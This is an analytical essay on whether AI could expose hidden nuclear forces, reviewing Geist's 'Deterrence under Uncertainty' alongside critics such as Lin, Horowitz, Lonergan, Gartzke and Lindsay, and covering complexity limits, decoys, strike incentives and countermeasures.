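A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, takes this much further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI can do, because the theory's results mainly describe fully general solutions to problems of unlimited size. There is good evidence for a milder version of this view. Finding the shortest tour through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest.

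Lin also allows that an approximate answer may be good enough. Some algorithms are guaranteed to find an answer within a certain factor, say two, of the best one. That may be enough for a general directing artillery, but it is much less useful for a disarming strike, because an algorithm guaranteed to find at least half of 20 launchers could miss 10 of them. A set of tracks can also score almost as well as the best set and still put several launchers in the wrong place. Typical results can be far better than the guaranteed minimum, but an attacker relying on that would risk losing its cities to the launchers it missed.

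In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh acknowledges that AI often succeeds with shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He adds that there are limits to how good these shortcuts can be, and that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems.

### Could a deceiver create the hard cases?

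A tracker's average performance is a poor guide when an opponent chooses the cases it faces. A hider can bunch vehicles together, make their paths cross, and move them when the enemy's satellites are out of view. It can also violate the assumptions behind the tracker's approximations. For example, a tracker designed for launchers that stay on roads will fail if the launchers leave the roads in a crisis after years of driving on them. In War on the Rocks, Geist and Blumenthal proposed tricks with genuine and faked signals that would likewise defeat software that relies on real launchers resembling its training data.

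This reply to Lin is sensible but unproven. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world in which NP-hard problems have hard cases, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. A hider in that world would gain little by looking for hard cases. Modern encryption assumes instead that people can produce hard problems quickly. But a hider has to create problems using trucks, roads and radio signals, and no one has shown that these problems are hard for the best tracking software.

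Many good tricks don't depend on giving the finder a hard computation. Suppose ten identical trucks, one of them carrying a missile, drive into a tunnel and leave by ten different roads. If the sensors can't tell the trucks apart, each has a 10 percent chance of being the right one. More computing power can't improve on that estimate, because the finder lacks information.

Unreliable and missing data seem to protect nuclear forces more than the difficulty of the computations does. Computers have become enormously faster since the 1950s, yet militaries still can't see everything, as we would expect if they lacked information more than computing power. This is only weak evidence, because poor organization and immature software could also explain why militaries still can't see everything.

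### The hider's own planning problem

Planning the best possible deception is probably even harder than seeing through it. The hider would have to work out what the enemy would conclude from each arrangement of launchers, decoys and signals, so every step of its search would include an inference problem of the kind that Cooper proved hard. A fog-of-war machine is also a computer, so the same limits apply to it.

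The hider has an easier standard to meet than the finder, because the hider's plan only has to be confusing enough, while the finder has to be right about nearly every launcher. Sometimes choosing at random is sufficient, which takes almost no computing power. Suppose each of 20 launchers has its own 10 shelters and moves to a random one every night without being seen. An attacker who can strike only one shelter per launcher has a 1 in 10^20 chance of destroying them all, and no amount of computing power would improve those odds.

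The physical work is much harder than the mathematics. The state has to build the shelters, hide the movements and stop crews from settling into habits. A more ambitious plan, with thousands of decoys and false transmissions, gives the planning software more chances to leave a pattern that the finder's software can learn.

### Does an attacker need the whole picture?

Lin calls the goal that Geist criticizes a "God's-eye view" of everything that might matter to a commander's decision. Geist argues that computing such a view is a problem of very high complexity. An attacker hunting a few dozen launchers needs much less information, just a position for each one. It doesn't have to know which launcher is which, where the enemy's infantry is, or what the enemy's generals intend.

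The computation also shrinks when the launchers are far apart. If 20 of them travel in 10 widely separated pairs, the finder can treat each pair on its own, and there are 1,024 ways to match the launchers seen on one pass with those seen on the next, instead of 2.4 × 10^18. An attacker that could watch every launcher continuously from the moment it left its base would have little to compute. The intractability argument is therefore stronger against Admiral Owens's forecast of seeing everything than against the fear of a disarming strike.

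The attacker needs very good data. Suppose it searches a million square kilometers of forest with a sensor that detects all 30 launchers but also raises one false alarm per thousand square kilometers. It then has 1,030 detections, of which about 3 percent are launchers. It also has to know that there is no thirty-first launcher, perhaps in a garage that no sensor has observed. The false-alarm rate of a real sensor and how often a drone loses a launcher in bad weather have to be measured rather than derived from theory, and states keep most of the results secret.

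### Much stronger AI

Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside in 2018, but Geist has since addressed it. RAND lists a 2025 paper by Geist, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, whose subtitle describes it as a "preliminary framework" for identifying fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. The title indicates that Geist expects some limits to hold even for AI far more capable than today's.

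In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, two other RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, make a similar argument. They look for defenses in limits set by computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. Their strongest example is a one-time pad, a code whose random key is as long as the message and is used only once. No intelligence can break it from the coded message alone, just as none could pick the right truck outside the tunnel.

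Complexity theorems also apply to any ordinary computer program, however clever, because they describe the problem and assume nothing about the solver. But a superintelligence could still make large improvements. It might find much better shortcuts for the cases that actually arise, design sensors that distinguish the ten trucks by their weight, or break into the network where the hider keeps its movement orders.

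## 2023 to 2026: What widespread deception would mean for nuclear stability

Hidden missiles and submarines help strategic stability, because an enemy who can't find them has little reason to strike first. If Geist is right that neither more data nor faster computers will expose them, AI should leave that protection in place. But with widespread deception, each side would also know less about the other. Geist and Blumenthal wrote in 2019 that AI might make deception so effective that countries can no longer judge the military balance. They expected this "deception-dominant world" to be "more jittery."

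A state that knows its rival is hiding something, but not what, is likely to feel insecure even if its own intelligence systems work well. Geist and Blumenthal thought rivals who sincerely tried to be open would still struggle to reassure each other, since neither could rule out that the other was putting up a high-tech false front. They expected governments to spend more, watch each other more closely and wear out their forces by keeping them on alert.

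The critic Simon Ings noted the same theme in a New Scientist review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, which the bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes. In Ings's summary, fakery is so cheap and effective that fog-of-war machines would favor neither side in a conflict, only "those who seek to confound."

### How deception affects the decision to strike first

A calculation shows how hiding forces can prevent a war even between nervous rivals. Let R be the damage a state expects if the enemy strikes first, S the damage it expects from retaliation if it strikes first itself, and q its leader's estimate of the probability that the enemy is about to attack. A leader who only wants to limit the damage will strike first if S is less than q × R, that is, if q is greater than S/R.

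If R is 100 and a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, S might be 40, and the leader would strike once q passed 40 percent. If the enemy has hidden its weapons well, S might instead be 95, and the leader would have to be 95 percent sure that an attack was coming before striking. A crisis that raised q from 5 to 50 percent would lead to war in the first case but not in the second.

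Deception can also raise q. Decoys leaving their bases, accompanied by false radio traffic, may look like a real dispersal of missiles before an attack. A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the leader knows S. If software wrongly reports that it has found nearly every launcher, the leader may think S is 40 when it is really 95, and uncertainty the leader is unaware of won't discourage an attack.

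Some evidence suggests that people overlook this kind of uncertainty. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than people without the aid. They missed events the aid had not pointed out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

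In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) uses this experiment to explain why new military AI could be dangerous. He expects militaries to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. During the early period, they might take chances in a crisis because they believe AI gives them superior surveillance. Horowitz cites Geist's book among earlier studies but doesn't respond to it. His point still matters for Geist's argument, because a fog-of-war machine protects its owner best when the enemy's software shows how uncertain its results are.

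### "Tempered optimism" and "winnable" wars

Geist discussed the book's "tempered optimism" in a December 2023 radio interview with Scott Simon, which the Missouri public radio station KBIA published as a transcript. Geist said that militaries are very interested in AI but not eager to replace human decision-makers with machines. Geist also considers unjustified pessimism unhelpful and wants governments to hedge against plausible threats, including some that no one yet takes seriously.

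Geist is optimistic about avoiding catastrophe. But according to a library catalogue's summary of his book, he also argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence and strategic stability even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

One of Geist's worries is that machines might be better than people at bargaining through threats because they are more ruthless. He fears this more than machines that are more intelligent than people. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that the more rational side does not always win a contest of threats. For example, someone who publicly throws away a hearing aid can no longer be talked out of a threat, so the other side has to give way.

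Deception could make such threats harder to judge. A government might claim that a computer will retaliate automatically and that no one can stop it, and its rivals might have no way to check. For example, Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how the Perimeter system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, Perimeter would give local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

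The book's statement that "some nuclear wars are potentially winnable" alarmed Simon most. Geist replied that this is true only when the victim allows the attacker to win. For example, a president might mistake a real attack for a false alarm and not retaliate in time. If no retaliation came, enough of the world might survive for the attacker to dominate it.

This condition is hard to meet. A president who wrongly dismissed a warning would learn the truth when the first warheads landed, and submarines at sea could still retaliate. To win, the attacker would also need the surviving leaders to be unable or unwilling to order retaliation. Geist's example shows why a state might want to deceive its rival's warning system, but given these obstacles, it is not an argument that a nuclear war would be worth starting.

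### Hiding forces and deceiving warning systems

Hiding a launcher and faking an attack both depend on deceiving the enemy's sensors, but they have very different effects on stability.

| What the deceiver does | What the enemy doesn't know | Likely effect on stability |
|---|---|---|
| Hides where its weapons are | Where to aim | Good, because a disarming strike is harder |
| Hides how many weapons it has | How much retaliation to expect | Mixed, because the enemy may be deterred but also build more weapons |
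| Imitates an attack | Whether missiles are coming | Bad, because the enemy may launch its own |
| Disguises a real attack | Whether it has to respond | Bad, because the attacker may hope to escape retaliation |
| Secretly prepares to block launch orders | Whether its own weapons will work | Bad, because both sides may think they would win |

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so instead of reporting an attack. No one had tried to deceive the system. Horowitz discusses the case because a military that trusted its warning software completely might remove officers like Petrov, and any who remained might defer to the software.

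AI may be especially unreliable at warning of nuclear attacks. Developers have to train warning software on simulations because they have no large collection of data from real attacks. Horowitz adds that adversaries or third parties might hack the software or feed it false signals. But he doubts that most militaries would fully automate the task, since they want reliable systems and control over their own nuclear weapons. Recognizing an apparent launch faster could even help by giving leaders more time to check whether it is real.

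Simon asked Geist whether a third party with good AI skills could convince the United States and Russia that they were attacking each other. Geist answered that this remains "pretty difficult" for now because of how governments confirm an attack. The United States, for example, compares reports from satellites that detect the heat of a launch with reports from radars that track the missiles. A forger would have to fool both systems with the same imaginary attack. But Geist called AI's growing potential for deception the main development to worry about.

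*Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, examines secret attacks on the networks that carry launch orders. Nuclear weapons influence an enemy because a state can display them, but a cyberattack works only if the enemy doesn't know about it. A state that had broken into its rival's launch network could not reveal this, because the rival would repair the network. In a crisis, both states would therefore refuse to back down, the rival because it believed its missiles worked and the attacker because it believed they didn't. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this most dangerous when the two sides are very unequal, as the United States and North Korea are.

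Gartzke and Lindsay write about cyber operations, so they don't directly rebut Geist's claim about hiding forces. Deterrence requires the enemy to know that a second-strike force exists, but not where it is. Britain, for example, announces that it always has at least one missile submarine at sea but keeps its position secret. A fog-of-war machine would cause a problem like the one Gartzke and Lindsay describe if it attacked launch networks, or if its owner faked so much that the enemy began to dismiss real weapons as decoys.

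### What rivals can still show each other

Lonergan (2025) responds to Geist more directly in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasting him with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think a rival's progress toward superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. In Lonergan's summary, Geist believes AI could help military deception and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

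Lonergan thinks no general answer is possible, because "military AI" and "deterrence" each cover several things. Software that analyzes intelligence raises different problems from an autonomous drone, a cyberattack or a program that advises leaders. Deterring an attack in a particular crisis is different from discouraging unwanted behavior over many years. These distinctions qualify Geist's claim but don't refute it, and Lonergan presents the essay's conclusions as propositions for other researchers to test.

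Two of the propositions conflict with Geist's. Lonergan argues that opacity, which is closely related to deception, makes it harder to judge an enemy's capabilities, intentions and credibility. Deterrence also requires reassurance, because a state has to believe that it won't be attacked if it complies. Better information about an enemy's intentions can therefore make war less likely, if the AI supplying it is reliable.

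States can sometimes provide this information without giving away their weapons' positions. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side, on request, to display mobile launchers in the open at their bases so that the other's satellites could count them. Each side could then move and hide its launchers. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors also worked at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory in Russia, where they could monitor the missiles leaving it.

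Counting launchers at the factory helps show that there are no others elsewhere, which satellites can't do. It also suggests that Geist and Blumenthal's pessimism about transparency is too general, because an inspector standing next to a missile is harder to fool than a camera in orbit. But inspections require both governments to cooperate, and American and Russian inspectors have not visited each other's nuclear bases since 2020. Fog-of-war machines might also conflict with future treaties if those treaties, like Cold War agreements, prohibit concealment that prevents satellites from verifying compliance.

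Karadeniz criticizes *Deterrence under Uncertainty* for offering no specific recommendations on arms control, crisis management or international norms, and for saying little about non-Western views, South Asia or the Middle East. These are serious omissions in a book about stability. The same fog-of-war machine could affect two large countries with submarines differently from neighbors whose missiles would arrive in minutes.

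### Reconstructivist deterrence

In traditional deterrence, the defender threatens an attacker with retaliation or convinces it that an attack would fail. Both approaches take the enemy's way of thinking as given and try to change the expected costs and benefits of attacking. According to Karadeniz, Geist proposes a third approach called reconstructivist deterrence, in which the defender tries to change how the enemy interprets events and what it values.

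A general might think that the side with more surviving warheads wins a nuclear war. A threat of retaliation would make the general expect a worse count. Reconstructivist deterrence would instead try to persuade the general that the count doesn't matter, because no one could win such a war.

Karadeniz says that engineered multistability, which means arranging forces so that sensor readings support several interpretations, puts this idea into practice. It could stop an enemy from deciding confidently, but it is much less clear that ambiguous readings would change what the enemy values, or change it in the way the deceiver wanted. A general who can't tell an exercise from an attack may become more cautious, or may assume the worst. It is also hard to see how a state could test whether it had changed how a rival thinks, so this part of Geist's argument is more speculative than the claim that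 decoys can protect launchers.

### Countermeasures and the speed of AI progress

Lin gives the book the most favorable of these reviews, calling it essential reading for strategic analysts. He particularly approves of a point he thinks most other writers miss: if a state sees its second-strike force becoming easier to find, it will do everything it can to protect that force. Forecasts of vulnerable nuclear forces often assume that the threatened state will keep operating its weapons as it does today, which Lin finds absurd.

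This argument is convincing about what states will try to do, but a successful countermeasure may still make war more likely. Lin's historical examples include the use of multiple warheads to overcome missile defenses. Those warheads made retaliation more certain, but they also allowed one missile to destroy several enemy silos, which made striking first more attractive.

Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also expect countermeasures, which they discussed with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Their argument is about nuclear deterrence in general and isn't a reply to Geist.

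Many of the countermeasures they describe are simple. A state can cover roads with netting or make its launchers drive faster. After an hour of driving in open country, a launcher could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometers at 40 kilometers an hour, or about 11,300 at 60. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In a crisis, a state could also attack the enemy's satellites to create gaps in their coverage, but Lalwani acknowledged that this would be provocative.

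Winter-Levy argued that submarines would remain hard to find even with much better AI. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far, but it becomes distorted on the way and has to be picked out from the noise of the ocean. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. An attacker would have to find all of them at once, because a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's estimate.

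But countermeasures take time, and Winter-Levy thinks the result may depend on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. If it does, a rival's forces could be vulnerable for a while, even if the rival would eventually find a way to protect them.

Winter-Levy adds that some breakthroughs would be hard to notice. Other countries could see a state covering the ocean floor with sensors, but they might not know that its software had become much better at interpreting data it already had. Suppose a country needs three years to build convincing decoys. If it takes a year to discover that a rival's new software has exposed its launchers, they will be vulnerable for four years. If the rival first has to spend two years installing visible sensors, the country can start building decoys when installation begins, and its launchers will be vulnerable for only one year.

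This is the best objection to Lin's argument, because a threatened state can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about. But the state can reduce the danger by building decoys and changing its routines before it has evidence that anyone has found its weapons. The attacker also has to adapt its institutions by testing the new system, changing its plans and persuading its leaders to trust the results.

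That last step may be the hardest. Lalwani doubted that a president would believe that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, or would start a nuclear war on that basis, since no one can rehearse such an attack against the real enemy. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect restraint, but they depend on political judgment, which might be different in a severe crisis.

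### Confidence in one's own forces

A nuclear state also has to believe that its own weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI, such as automating its attack warning. He suggests this may explain why American officials have been reluctant to use AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea and Pakistan might be even more tempted. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test this.

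If he is right, deception could have a second benefit that Geist's critics tend to overlook. A state that trusts its decoys would have less reason to put its missiles under automatic control or to launch them at the first sign of an attack. But Paul Bracken, whom Geist and Blumenthal quote, observed that it is hard to prove that deception will work. A government may have hidden its weapons well and still worry that the enemy has found them. That worry could be strongest in countries like North Korea, which have few weapons and little room to move them.
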